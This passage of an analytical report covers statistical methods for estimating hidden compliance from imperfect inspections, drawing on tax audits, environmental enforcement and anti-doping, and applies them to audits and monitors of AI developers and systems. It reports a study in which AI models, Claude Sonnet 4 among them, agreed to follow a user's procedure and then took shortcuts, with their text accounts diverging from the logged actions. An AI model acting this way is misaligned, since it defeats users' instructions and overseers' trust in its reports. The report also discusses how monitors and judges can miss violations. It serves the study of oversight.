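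Bizet and colleagues used 234 annual observations of 50 reactors from 2008 to 2015. They measured outside scrutiny by the budgets of local monitoring commissions, which ranged from €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. A commission might get more money because its plant seemed unsafe, so they looked at budget changes caused by errors in local governments' revenue forecasts. An extra €2,000 a year led to about 1% more reported incidents, with no significant change in safety. They concluded that managers were reporting a larger share of the incidents that occurred.

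For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to an automatic shutdown is an incident that an outsider notices independently, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. If a developer's own reports rise while incidents noticed by outsiders stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. Such incidents are rare, so a trend would take a long time to see.

### Tax audits and the missing half

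An inspector may also find part of a violation. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no detection equation with one for the share of evasion that an examiner finds. Evasion is *x*₁β₁ + ε₁ dollars, or zero if that number is negative. The detected share is *x*₂β₂ + ε₂, cut off at zero and at one. The standard deviations of the two εs, σ₁ and σ₂, are now also unknown. The probability that an audit finds nothing is

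1 − Φ(*x*₁β₁/σ₁) × Φ(*x*₂β₂/σ₂),

which has the same form as before. A finding of *Y* dollars is more complicated. An examiner who reports $1,000 may have found all of a $1,000 evasion, half of a $2,000 evasion or a quarter of a $4,000 one. The likelihood adds up all these possibilities:

*f*(*Y*) × P(everything detected) + ∫ *f*(*y*) × *g*(*Y*/*y*) × (1/*y*) d*y*,

where *f* is the density of true evasion, *g* is the density of the detected share, and the integral runs over every amount *y* greater than *Y*.

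The data came from a research programme in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audited a sample of taxpayers. Feinstein used 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. The IRS oversampled groups it thought prone to evasion, such as business owners, but it knew by how much, so it could correct for this with weights. Examiners found understated income on about two thirds of returns, after weighting.

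In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the sampled returns, enough for Feinstein to estimate a separate detection rate for each examiner. The share of cases in which an examiner found evasion ranged from 25% to more than 90%. Examiners still differed widely after Feinstein controlled for the taxpayers' income, occupation and other characteristics, which could explain some of the variation. On average, examiners detected about half of the money evaded.

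Feinstein estimated that true evasion was 1.94 times detected evasion in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985. By these estimates, examiners missed almost a dollar of evasion for every dollar they found. The article gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 for this multiplier, but its results table labels the same margins as standard errors. If the table is right, the interval for 1982 would be about 1.25 to 2.63.

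The IRS already had an estimate based on a different method. In a 1976 study, examiners audited taxpayers without seeing the documents that employers, banks and others send to the government. The IRS then compared the audits with those documents. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, for every $1.00 of unreported income shown in the documents that examiners found, they missed another $2.28. The multiplier for this income was 3.28, equivalent to a sensitivity of 30%.

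Using this and other studies, the IRS had estimated evasion by people who filed returns for 1982 at $46.2 billion, and Feinstein's estimate was $47 billion. This agreement is the best evidence for his model, since the two methods rest on different principles. But both would miss undocumented income that examiners can't find, such as many cash payments.

Despite the agreement, there are also problems with the details. Overstated deductions should be easier to detect than unreported income because they leave a paper trail, yet the model estimated that examiners detected a slightly smaller share of them. Senior examiners' estimated detection rate was 37% in 1982, compared with 50% for their junior colleagues, but in 1985 it was 52%, compared with 34%. Feinstein suggested that senior examiners had improved relative to junior ones, but such a large reversal in three years could also be a sign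 that the model was unstable.

Other results changed with the assumptions. When Feinstein allowed the unrecorded causes of evasion and detection to be correlated, the spread among examiners narrowed to between 40% and 70%. The detection rate of the best examiners, which determines everyone else's, ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the model. Feinstein warned that absolute detection rates are harder to identify than relative ones. He suggested having examiners of proven ability review a set of reference cases to show how much the others had missed.

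### How the IRS has used the multipliers

The IRS adopted detection controlled estimation for its study of 2001 tax returns. It applied four multipliers to the unreported income that examiners found in face-to-face audits. "High visibility" income includes wages, interest and pensions, while "low visibility" income includes business profits and rent.

| Tax return | High visibility income | Low visibility income |
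|---|---|---|
| Income under $100,000 and no business | 2.009 | 4.158 |
| Income of $100,000 or more, or a business | 2.340 | 3.348 |

A multiplier of 4.158 means that examiners found only 24% of the unreported income in that category.

Multipliers can't add hidden income to a return with a clean audit, because zero times any number is still zero. The IRS replaced them with a simulation, starting with its 2006 estimates. The current version calculates the probability that a return contains undetected income and the likely amount, then uses a random number to decide whether to add that amount to the return. It repeats this process ten times for each type of income, and the IRS averages the resulting tax estimates.

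For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). Nearly half of the published figure therefore comes from the model rather than from what examiners found. For people who run their own unincorporated businesses, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

Critics doubt that the method can support such a large correction. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether its estimates were too high or too low. The method scales every examiner's results up to those of a hypothetical "best" examiner, so it leaves out any evasion that all examiners miss. But if the examiners with the most findings are often wrong, the method scales everyone else's results up to match their errors.

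An IRS pilot study gave some support to the first concern. Specialists in wealthy taxpayers and regular research examiners reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different potential problems. If regular examiners never find the problems that specialists find, comparing regular examiners with one another will not reveal the omission.

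The IRS has trouble testing the method directly because, according to its officials, it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Its research sample has also shrunk, from 45,000 returns in 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 in most later years, and officials expect about 4,000 a year in future. An examiner generally needs at least 15 audits involving the same type of income before the model can estimate a detection rate, and fewer examiners will reach that number with a sample of 4,000.

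According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a publication due in summer 2026. The regular update of its tax gap estimates, due in autumn 2025, was running late. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest projection, $696 billion of unpaid tax for 2022, still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Even an agency with thousands of random audits can therefore end up relying on old evidence about how much its examiners miss.

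### Violations that officials prefer not to find

Inspectors may also miss violations because their managers would rather not find them. Konisky and Reenock studied this possibility under the US Clean Air Act, which state agencies largely enforce, in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice* (2013). They argued that senior managers want high compliance rates because legislators judge agencies by them, and so are tempted to overlook violations where residents have little power to protest. They called this motivated non-detection. A manager can do it without falsifying records, by sending inspectors elsewhere.

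The study covered about 40,000 facilities a year from 2001 to 2004. The outcome was whether the state had listed a facility as a high priority violator, which usually means that it had broken pollution limits. Konisky and Reenock used the yes-or-no form of detection controlled estimation but allowed the two εs to be correlated. To separate violation from detection, they assumed that the seniority of the official who signs enforcement actions and a penalty in the previous year affected only detection, and that an inspection in the previous year affected only the firm's decision to comply.

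Facilities in poorer and more Hispanic areas were more likely to be in violation, and officials were less likely to detect those violations. The researchers had expected the same pattern in African American areas but did not find it. They then estimated how many more violators would go undetected if the Hispanic share of the population rose by ten percentage points in areas where such a rise was plausible, which contained about 6,900 facilities. The estimate was about 150 where no local environmental justice groups were active and about 50 where such groups were very active. It was nearly 140 when senior managers signed enforcement actions and 80 when field officers did.

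These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions used to separate violation from detection. For the Hispanic share of the population, the estimated coefficient was 0.0069 in the violation equation and −0.0069 in the detection equation. The coefficients for social class were also almost exactly opposite. Such effects can largely cancel out in the official record, so the data contain little direct evidence of either. The estimated effects were smaller in a simpler model of recorded violations alone.

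The model's assumption that recent inspections don't help officials detect violations also looks doubtful. Konisky and Reenock expected a recent inspection to make a firm more careful, but according to the model, facilities that a state had inspected in the previous year were more likely to be in violation. This may be because states inspect the worst polluters more often, or because recent inspections do help officials detect violations. Independent inspectors could settle the matter by visiting a random sample of facilities that the states had listed as compliant.

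AI regulators and auditors could face a similar temptation. A state that has promoted its AI law as a success may prefer to find no violations, as may an auditor that wants its contract renewed. An analyst could test for this bias among auditors by comparing the findings of those who depend on the developer for future work with the findings of those who do not, provided that the developer did not choose its own auditor.

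### When the same inspector returns

Inspectors can also become less observant, or more lenient, as they get to know a business. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) used Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 to compare inspectors who were new to a restaurant with inspectors on their second visit. The new inspectors reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations. Jin and Lee attributed the gap partly to differences in how strict individual inspectors were and partly to the new inspectors' fresh eyes.

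The comparison does not show how many violations a restaurant had, because a new inspector may notice real problems that a colleague had stopped seeing, or may write up trivial ones. Sending two inspectors on the same day, without letting them confer, would help distinguish these explanations.

Annual AI audits by the same firm could lose sensitivity in the same way. Suppose a new auditor has a sensitivity of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, and would find 15% more violations than a returning one. The returning auditor's sensitivity is then about 0.70, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.21 to 0.32. A model that ignored this would raise its estimate of a developer's compliance too much after each clean audit. When a new auditor later found more problems, the model would wrongly indicate that the developer's compliance had worsened.

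### Blood tests and the Athlete Biological Passport

The World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 to detect the effects of doping in an athlete's blood instead of the drug itself. Its main markers include haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of young red blood cells. Blood transfusions and the hormone EPO change both, and the changes can last longer than any trace of the drug.

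The passport compares each new result with a range calculated for that athlete. At first the range reflects variation among athletes. As results accumulate, a Bayesian model shifts the range towards the athlete's own average and narrows it. Suppose that athletes' average haemoglobin levels have a mean of 148 grams per litre and a standard deviation of 8, and that one athlete's results vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. The 99% range for a first test is then 124 to 172. After five tests that average 140, the range for the sixth is 127 to 155. A result of 160, which would have been within the range for the first test, is therefore suspicious in the sixth.

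A 99% range sets the specificity in advance, but a clean athlete who takes 20 tests still has an 18% chance of at least one abnormal result if the errors are independent. After an abnormal result, experts therefore review the athlete's profile for other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude, and three of them must agree that doping is likely before the authorities proceed.

The range does not measure sensitivity, because the model describes only the blood of athletes who are not doping. To measure sensitivity, researchers have given drugs to volunteers. Ashenden and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*, injected ten people with small doses of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total amount of haemoglobin in their bodies rose by about 10%, as much as from a transfusion of two bags of blood. The passport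 software flagged none of them during the treatment.

Ten misses out of ten are still compatible with a sensitivity of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the ten clean audits. But a clean passport is weak evidence against this kind of doping. If the sensitivity were 10% and the specificity 99%, a normal result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.91 and would lower a 10% probability of doping only to 9.2%. An athlete who was already doping at the first test could also be hard to catch, because the model would calculate the athlete's baseline from doped samples. A monitor that looks for changes in a developer's behaviour would have the same weakness if the developer had never complied.

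### What AI oversight lacks

All of these fields have far more data than AI oversight, and most have some way of checking the estimates:

| Field | Data | Possible check against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | More than 1,000 inspections | Abnormal occurrences; events that plants cannot hide |
| US income tax | Thousands of research audits a year | Documents from employers and banks |
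| Clean Air Act | About 40,000 facilities a year | Independent inspections of a random sample |
| Florida restaurants | Eight years of inspections | Two inspectors on the same day |
| Athletes' blood | Repeated tests of each athlete | Volunteers who take known doses |

Detection controlled estimation needs many cases for each inspector. Suppose three audit firms split the six companies that signed the White House accord evenly and audit each company once a year. At two audits a year, each firm would need seven and a half years to reach the 15 cases that the IRS usually requires of an examiner. By then, the firms' staff and methods would have changed, and so would the models they were auditing.

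The cases would also be harder to compare. Tax examiners apply one tax code to everyone, while each AI developer writes its own safety framework. If one auditor finds twice as many violations as another, that auditor may be more thorough, or may have audited a company that made more promises.

Tax researchers have random samples, which include people nobody suspected. Illinois does not need to sample, because its audit requirement covers every developer above the thresholds. The way developers and auditors are matched is a more serious problem. If developers choose their own auditors, those with something to hide may choose the least thorough. A lenient auditor's clients might then look unusually compliant because the auditor reports few findings. Random assignment would remove this bias, which is another reason to consider California's proposal that the state assign auditors.

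Because there are few developers, regulators can afford to audit each one twice, which the IRS cannot do with its taxpayers. Suppose one team finds six violations at a developer and a second, independent team finds five, three of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's violations, so its sensitivity is about 50%, and the developer probably has about ten violations in total, of which the two teams found eight. The estimate would be too low if some violations were hard for both teams to find, but unlike detection controlled estimation, this method does not need data from dozens of companies.

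## Which models have been built for compliance and AI monitoring, and what have they shown?

In 2026 several researchers proposed statistical models for monitoring either compliance with rules or the behaviour of AI systems. Of those discussed here, only Rule-State Inference estimates how far regulated organisations, in this case taxpaying firms, follow the law. The others estimate or check the condition of an AI system while it runs. None has been fitted to audit records of AI developers, and the evidence for them comes mostly from theorems, simulations and benchmarks.

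### Compliance across a population of firms

Rule-State Inference, Atarmla's model of tax compliance in Togo, takes the rules as given and estimates how well a population of firms follows them. Its main evidence is *s*, the tax a firm declares divided by the tax it should owe. The model converts this ratio to *t* = ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], which can take any value and so suits a normal distribution. For rule *i*, each firm's signal follows

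*t* ~ N(φᵢ + δᵢ, σᵢ²),

where φᵢ is the population's compliance, δᵢ is the drift in the rule's application, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise. Because one period's data fix only the sum of φᵢ and δᵢ, the split depends on the priors.

The fitting method can hide this problem. Atarmla uses mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating the unknowns as independent. But once the data have fixed the sum of compliance and drift, a higher value for one means a lower value for the other. With 1,000 signals about value-added tax (VAT) and the paper's priors, and ignoring any link between rules, the method would give compliance a standard deviation of 0.01. The exact value is about 0.19, so a regulator would see a precise-looking estimate of compliance even though the data cannot separate it from drift.

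The shared "compliance culture" factor, η, links the rules:

φᵢ ~ N(μᵢ + ρτᵢη, τᵢ²(1 − ρ²)).

Here μᵢ is the level of compliance that officials expect, τᵢ is the standard deviation around it, and ρ is the strength of the link. The compliance levels for any two rules have a correlation of ρ². Suppose officials discover that compliance with one rule is two standard deviations below what they expected. If ρ is 0.7, their forecast for every other rule falls by about one standard deviation. If ρ is 0.3, it falls by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

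An AI regulator could use such a factor to learn about safety testing from evidence about late publication. But the model gives every pair of rules the same correlation, and late publication may well be more closely correlated with late incident reports than with weak testing.

A regulator would also need evidence on many rules to estimate the factor. In Atarmla's model, all firms share the same φᵢ and δᵢ, so adding firms averages out only the noise. With the paper's five tax rules, its priors and a known ρ of 0.7, an unlimited number of firms would reduce the standard deviation of η only from 1 to about 0.46. The paper's theorem that the uncertainty about η vanishes as signals accumulate therefore doesn't follow from the model as defined.

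These estimates describe the population. For an individual firm, the model compares the firm's signal with μᵢ, and a score above 0.5 means the firm is below the standard. For VAT, the standard corresponds to declaring 80% of the tax due, so a firm that declared 85% would score 0.41 and pass, even though it owed more tax. The score therefore measures whether a firm does worse than officials expect, not whether it breaks the law.

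The score also depends on whether the rule applies, which is the same question OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about. In the paper's worked example, a firm that declared a turnover of 72 million CFA francs and no VAT gets a score close to 1. But the legal threshold for VAT in the example is 100 million, so the firm would owe no VAT unless it had understated its turnover.

The model treats missing signals as missing at random, although Atarmla acknowledges that firms in violation have a reason to withhold evidence. As a partial remedy, the model gives a silent firm the same probability of falling below the standard as a typical firm. All silent firms therefore get the same score for a given rule, and their silence never counts against them.

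Atarmla has designed a test with 2,000 synthetic firms, in which 18% to 20% of the signals for each rule are missing, and plans another in which firms in violation withhold signals more often. Neither test has numerical results yet, so the model has no measured error rate, even on simulated firms. Atarmla also outlines an extension that would use a Kalman filter to carry estimates from one tax period to the next.

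### Hidden risks in a running system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply a latent-state model to a deployed AI system. The monitor sees the system's inputs and outputs, but nothing inside it. It uses these interactions to estimate a fast-changing state, which describes the current exchange, and three slow-changing states, which describe the risks from the system's training data, hardware and model. Each state has a normal distribution that depends on its own previous value, the latest interaction and the monitor's last intervention.

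The monitor predicts the next interaction and then calculates how surprising the outcome was, using the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had given that outcome. An event with a predicted probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. Banerjee and Raju note that surprise does not measure risk, since an unusual request may be harmless and a harmful answer may be routine. The monitor therefore uses a variational approximation to update all four states after every interaction, surprising or not.

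It then condenses each slow state into a rating from 0 to 1. If the rating exceeds a limit, the monitor can restrict a dataset, reduce the available computing power or switch to a safer model. An outside auditor would seldom have enough control over the system to do this.

Separating the three risks is difficult for the same reason as separating compliance from drift. Bad training data and a flawed training method might lead to the same harmful answer in a conversation. Banerjee and Raju describe the division as operational and do not claim that behaviour alone can determine each part uniquely. Their results on attributing risk to a component assume that the components have distinguishable effects.

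Experiments can help distinguish between possible causes of harmful answers. If the monitor cuts off one dataset and the harmful answers stop, that dataset becomes a more likely cause. CENTRY can learn from a database of such experiments, along with audits and incident investigations. To keep the monitor from treating its own guesses as facts, its diagnoses enter the database as provisional records and become training examples only when later evidence supports them.

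The paper contains 28 theorems, each with its own assumptions. One gives conditions for keeping all three risks within their limits for a given time with a chosen probability. If that probability is 95% over ten steps, the total probability of failure can be at most 5%. Three risks at each of ten steps make 30 possible failures, so dividing the 5% evenly allows each a probability of about 0.17%. The monitor meets the target if its estimates of these probabilities are accurate enough and it can always find an intervention that keeps them low enough.

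The assumptions are much harder to establish than the conclusion. By the same calculation as for clean audits, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.17% would take about 1,800 independent checks without a failure. Each check would have to reveal the true risk from the data, hardware or model, and Banerjee and Raju say this risk generally can't be observed directly.

Another theorem bounds a measure of excess risk in the long run. It assumes that the measure falls by a fixed share at each step on average, apart from a small error. If the share is 20% and the error is 0.01, the long-run average excess is at most 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. However, the measure uses the monitor's own ratings, so the theorem would hold even if the monitor rated a dangerous system as safe.

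Besides its theorems, the paper gives one illustrative example. It can show how the parts of CENTRY fit together, but measuring CENTRY's error rates would require many systems whose true risks are known.

### Do extra hidden states improve predictions?

Researchers can test a latent-state model without observing the hidden state by checking whether it predicts new observations better than a simpler model does. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave each LLM a long series of benchmark tasks in one continuous conversation, with separate conversations for reasoning and coding, and recorded whether each answer was right. The hidden state was the condition of the conversation, which might make the next answer more or less likely to be right.

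The researchers fitted hidden Markov models with one to four states to the first 70% of each series and used them to predict the rest. They assumed constant transition probabilities and estimated them by simulation. With one state, the answers are independent apart from the type of task. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answers, so a higher score is better:

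| | Claude, reasoning | Claude, coding | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, one state | −72.43 | −21.54 | −70.20 | −25.63 |
| Log score, three states | −72.22 | −23.05 | −70.38 | −25.36 |
| Likelihood ratio, three states to one | 1.24 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues adopted three states for Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding, and one state for the other two series. The evidence for three states is very weak. Someone who started out thinking one and three states equally likely would end up only 55% confident in three for Claude's reasoning and 57% for GPT-5.2's coding. The strongest result in the table favours a single state for Claude's coding, by more than four to one.

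The three states fitted to Claude's reasoning look meaningful at first. Claude answered correctly 95% of the time in the best state, 66% in the middle one and 16% in the worst. The estimated transition probabilities imply that the states last an average of about 45, 21 and 16 tasks, respectively.

The researchers also found that the three-state model gave a wider range of plausible values for Claude's reliability than a model that treats answers as independent, which they took to suggest that assuming independence leads to overconfidence. But when they shuffled the answers, which should destroy any effect of earlier tasks on later ones, the 95% interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. In a simulation with truly independent answers, the three-state model's interval was 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for the independent model, and its estimate was further from the truth. Much of the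 extra width therefore seems to come from adding states, whether or not the answers depend on one another.

The method can detect hidden states when they persist strongly from task to task. In a simulation where the hidden state had a 90% chance of staying the same after each task, the three-state model's log score was 21 points higher than the independent model's. The three-state model had no comparable advantage on the real conversations, but the researchers had assembled these from benchmarks, so they may not resemble ordinary use.

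An analyst could use the same test before adding "recent" and "entrenched" violations to a model of developers' compliance. But with one audit a year, 30% of a ten-year record is only three audits, so the analyst could hardly distinguish between the models using predictions for a single developer.

### Scores, promises and logs

Other tools give a running AI system a score without estimating a probability of compliance. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose RiskGate, which decides whether an AI agent may take each action. It allows an action only if

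*S* ≥ *U* + *SB* + *RG* + ε,

where *S* is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly and ε is a safety margin. The other terms estimate unobserved risk. *U* measures drift in the agent's behaviour, *SB* measures unequal treatment of different groups, and *RG* covers patterns that appear only over several actions, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination.

RiskGate measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when recent behaviour matches behaviour in a reference period. If an agent used to approve 90% of requests and now approves 80%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.044. The change may be a fault, or the agent may be responding correctly to worse requests. Like the athletes' blood passport, this measure would miss a violation that began before the reference period. Marín and Chaudhary compared their design with published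 accounts of agent failures but left quantitative evaluation to later work.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) measured how accurate compliance scores are. It presents GovLLM, in which language-model judges score each response against criteria such as privacy and transparency. The overall score is a weighted average, but a system must also reach a minimum on each criterion, so a high score for transparency can't make up for a serious privacy failure. When the judges disagree too much, GovLLM refers the case to a person.

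Dussert tested four small language models as judges on 49 cases with reference answers. Agreement ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and changing the order of the questions reduced it by up to 25 percentage points. If the best judge were equally accurate for compliant and non-compliant responses, an adverse judgement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.691/0.309, or about 2.2. On the same assumption, the worst judge's ratio would be 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Larger models might do better, but Dussert chose models that could run on a single laptop so that sensitive data would not leave the organisation.

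A judge that reads only text may also lack the evidence it needs. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what AI models said about following a procedure with logs of their actions. In one test, the user told the model to open each file individually. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took a shortcut. None of the six models tested followed the instruction under default conditions. Compliance rose to 75% when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible. Compliance also depended on the task. It was 97% when the models were asked to keep an audit trail and 4% when they were asked to mask personal data. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

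Nine people who saw only the text of the sessions identified none of the 15 in which the model had complied. They agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tossing a coin for each session would have identified about seven of the 15, so the score of zero suggests that the raters were too suspicious or that the study had a strict rule for counting a session as identified. It does not by itself prove that the text contained no useful information.

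Shin also argues from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no analysis of a text can extract more information about behaviour than the text contains. The theorem rules out detecting violations only if the text contains no such information. In the same study, language models acting as auditors identified 40% of cases on average, and the best identified 60%. These figures may show that the text contained clues, but whether they do also depends on how many false alarms the auditors raised.

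The logs are much stronger evidence than the model's account because the software that runs the tools creates them independently. Similarly, a developer's internal test records are better evidence than its system card if an auditor can confirm that the records are complete.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) checked an agent's compliance directly from full records, without estimating a hidden state. They trained a small language model to audit a simulated flight-booking agent by posing as a customer. The agent had to follow 20 policies. Fixed software checks with access to the agent's hidden actions covered 16 of them, and a language model helped judge the other four. Over 50 conversations, the best of the trained auditors exposed violations of 12 policies (60%), while a larger untrained model exposed violations of seven. The 60% does not measure the auditors' sensitivity,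 because nobody knows whether the agent would ever have violated the other eight policies.

### From a system's condition to a developer's compliance

The proposals differ in what they estimate or check:

| Proposal | What it estimates or checks | Whose condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-State Inference | Compliance with each rule and a shared culture | A population of firms | Theorems; results on synthetic firms still to come |
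| CENTRY | Risks from data, hardware and model | A deployed AI system | Theorems and one illustrative example |
| Reliability model | State of a conversation | A language model | Four benchmark series and simulations |
| RiskGate | Bound on unobserved risk | An AI agent | Comparison with known failures |
| GovLLM | Compliance score for each response | A language model | 49 reference cases |
| Compliance Gap study | Difference between promises and logged actions | Six language models | 2,031 sessions |
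| PROBE | Policy violations | A simulated booking agent | 50 conversations for each auditor |

Rule-State Inference could in principle describe AI developers as a group, but it would need new rules, signals and priors. The other methods produce evidence about a system, which a model of developers could use as a proxy for their compliance. The analyst would then have to estimate how often systems misbehave when their developers comply and when they don't.

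Suppose, for illustration, that a system is in a risky condition in 30% of the months when its developer is in violation and in 10% of the months when it is compliant. Knowing that the system was in a risky condition would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. But a monitor can also be wrong. If it detects 80% of risky conditions and raises a false alarm in 10% of other months, the probability of an alarm is

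0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% when the developer is in violation,

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% when the developer is compliant.

The ratio falls to 1.8, so an alarm would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 17%, whereas an alarm from a perfect monitor would raise it to 25%. So even a good monitor of a system can provide only weak evidence about its developer's compliance.

To replace these invented figures with real ones, researchers would need monitoring results and audit findings for the same developers. The Illinois audits could supply the findings starting in 2028. Regulators could prepare by asking developers to keep dated records of their monitors' output, so that auditors can later compare them with the audit findings.

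## What if several signs share the same error?

Agreement among several proxies is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong at the same time. In the running example, the model's probability of a violation in month 12 was 19.9% before any new evidence. Suppose three proxies then raise alarms, each with the usual sensitivity of 0.4 and false-alarm rate of 0.1, so that each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the proxies are conditionally independent, so that they share no source of error, the ratios multiply to 64 and the probability of a violation rises to 94.1%.

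But a news monitor, a watchdog's rating and a language model that scans public documents might all raise alarms because of the same news story. The second and third alarms would then add no evidence, and the correct probability would be 49.8%, the same as after one alarm. If two of the alarms came from the same story and the third had a separate origin, the probability would be 79.9%.

Proxies can also be partly dependent. Vacek published a formula for two tests in 1985, which Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) use in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*. For two proxies it gives

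P(both alarms | violation) = *s*₁*s*₂ + cov(V),

P(both alarms | compliance) = *f*₁*f*₂ + cov(C),

where *s* is a proxy's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. The covariances, cov(V) and cov(C), measure how much more often the alarms coincide in each state than independence would predict. A covariance cannot exceed the smaller of the two alarm rates minus their product, which here is 0.24 in violation and 0.09 in compliance. If both are at half their maximum, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.055, so two alarms have a ratio of 5.1 instead of 16. The second alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.27.

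Even a weak correlation between the two proxies, 0.1 in both compliant and noncompliant months, cuts the likelihood ratio from 16 to 9.7. If the proxies were independent, both would raise false alarms in only 1% of compliant months, so a few shared false alarms nearly double that rate.

### Why proxies err together

The simplest reason several signs share an error is that they come from the same source. When a news article reports a watchdog's complaint, the article and the complaint are one piece of evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin and the Midas Project's founder both inferred that OpenAI's model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. Both were interpreting the same incident, so their agreement is better evidence of how to read that incident than of anything else OpenAI did.

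Proxies with separate origins can still respond to a common cause. A controversial model release may prompt complaints, critical articles and staff disclosures whether or not the developer has broken a rule. Suppose releases occur in 10% of months, regardless of compliance, and each proxy raises more alarms in those months:

| Probability of an alarm | Release month | Other month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
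| In violation | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| In compliance | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The averages are the usual error rates. If the release is the only thing that links the proxies, three alarms in a release month have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the probability of a violation from 19.9% to 52.8%. In any other month, the ratio is 216 and the probability rises to 98.2%. An analyst who ignored the release would get 94.1% in both cases.

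Signs produced by the same method can also share errors. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on animal disease tests, notes that tests based on similar principles tend to make the same wrong decisions more often. If two monitors searched system cards for the names of required tests, both would raise a false alarm when a developer had run a test but reported it under a different name.

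Finally, some violations are easier for every proxy to detect. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of examining stool for parasites under a microscope, where severe infections are easier to see. Another test that works better on severe cases will tend to miss the same mild ones. Suppose half of violations are serious, and each proxy detects them 70% of the time. The other half are minor, and each proxy detects them 10% of the time. The average sensitivity is still 0.4, but three alarms now have a ratio of 172 instead of 64, because a serious violation often triggers all three.

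In this case, the absence of alarms can be falsely reassuring. If none of the three proxies raises an alarm, the probability of a violation falls from 19.9% to 11.4%, whereas the independent model gives 6.8%. Adding more proxies that raise no alarm could never bring the probability below 11.0%, because they raise alarms no more often for a developer with a minor violation than for a compliant one.

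### When one proxy repeats itself

A single proxy's errors can also be correlated from month to month. After the alarm in month 12, the predict step gives a probability of 46.3% for month 13. A second, independent alarm would raise this to 77.5%. If the second alarm occurs only because the proxy is still responding to the old story, the estimate should stay at 46.3%.

When a proxy's errors persist from month to month, the analyst could let the chance of an alarm depend on last month's reading as well as on the current state. If an alarm last month raised the chance of another to 0.7 for a developer in violation and 0.55 for a compliant one, the second alarm would move the estimate only to 52.3%. Merging the alarms from different proxies within each month would not correct for these errors.

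Repeated errors also make the transition probabilities harder to learn. A model that assumes independent errors will tend to treat a long run of alarms as a long violation. It may then underestimate how quickly compliance changes and give old audits too much weight.

### How dependence distorts estimated error rates

An analyst who learns error rates from agreement among proxies faces a further problem. Suppose 20% of companies are in violation, and two of three proxies sometimes respond to the same false rumours. Both raise a false alarm at 2.5% of compliant companies, instead of the 0.5% that independence would produce. The formulas for three independent proxies would then give the following answers, even with unlimited data:

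| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of violation | 20% | 24% |
| First proxy: sensitivity, false-alarm rate | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.01 |
| Second proxy: sensitivity, false-alarm rate | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.07 |
| Third proxy: sensitivity, false-alarm rate | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.10 |

The formulas count many of the shared false alarms as violations. The two dependent proxies therefore look more accurate than they are, while the third appears to miss violations when it was right not to raise an alarm. The estimated likelihood ratio for an alarm from the first proxy is 80, but the true value is 16. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives formulas of this kind, concludes that they have no basis when conditional independence fails.

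These wrong estimates reproduce the frequencies of all eight alarm patterns exactly, so a test of the model's fit could not expose them. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the problem remains when the analyst allows for dependence but chooses the wrong form. With few tests, models that assume different forms can fit about equally well, even though the wrong form can bias the estimated error rates and prevalence.

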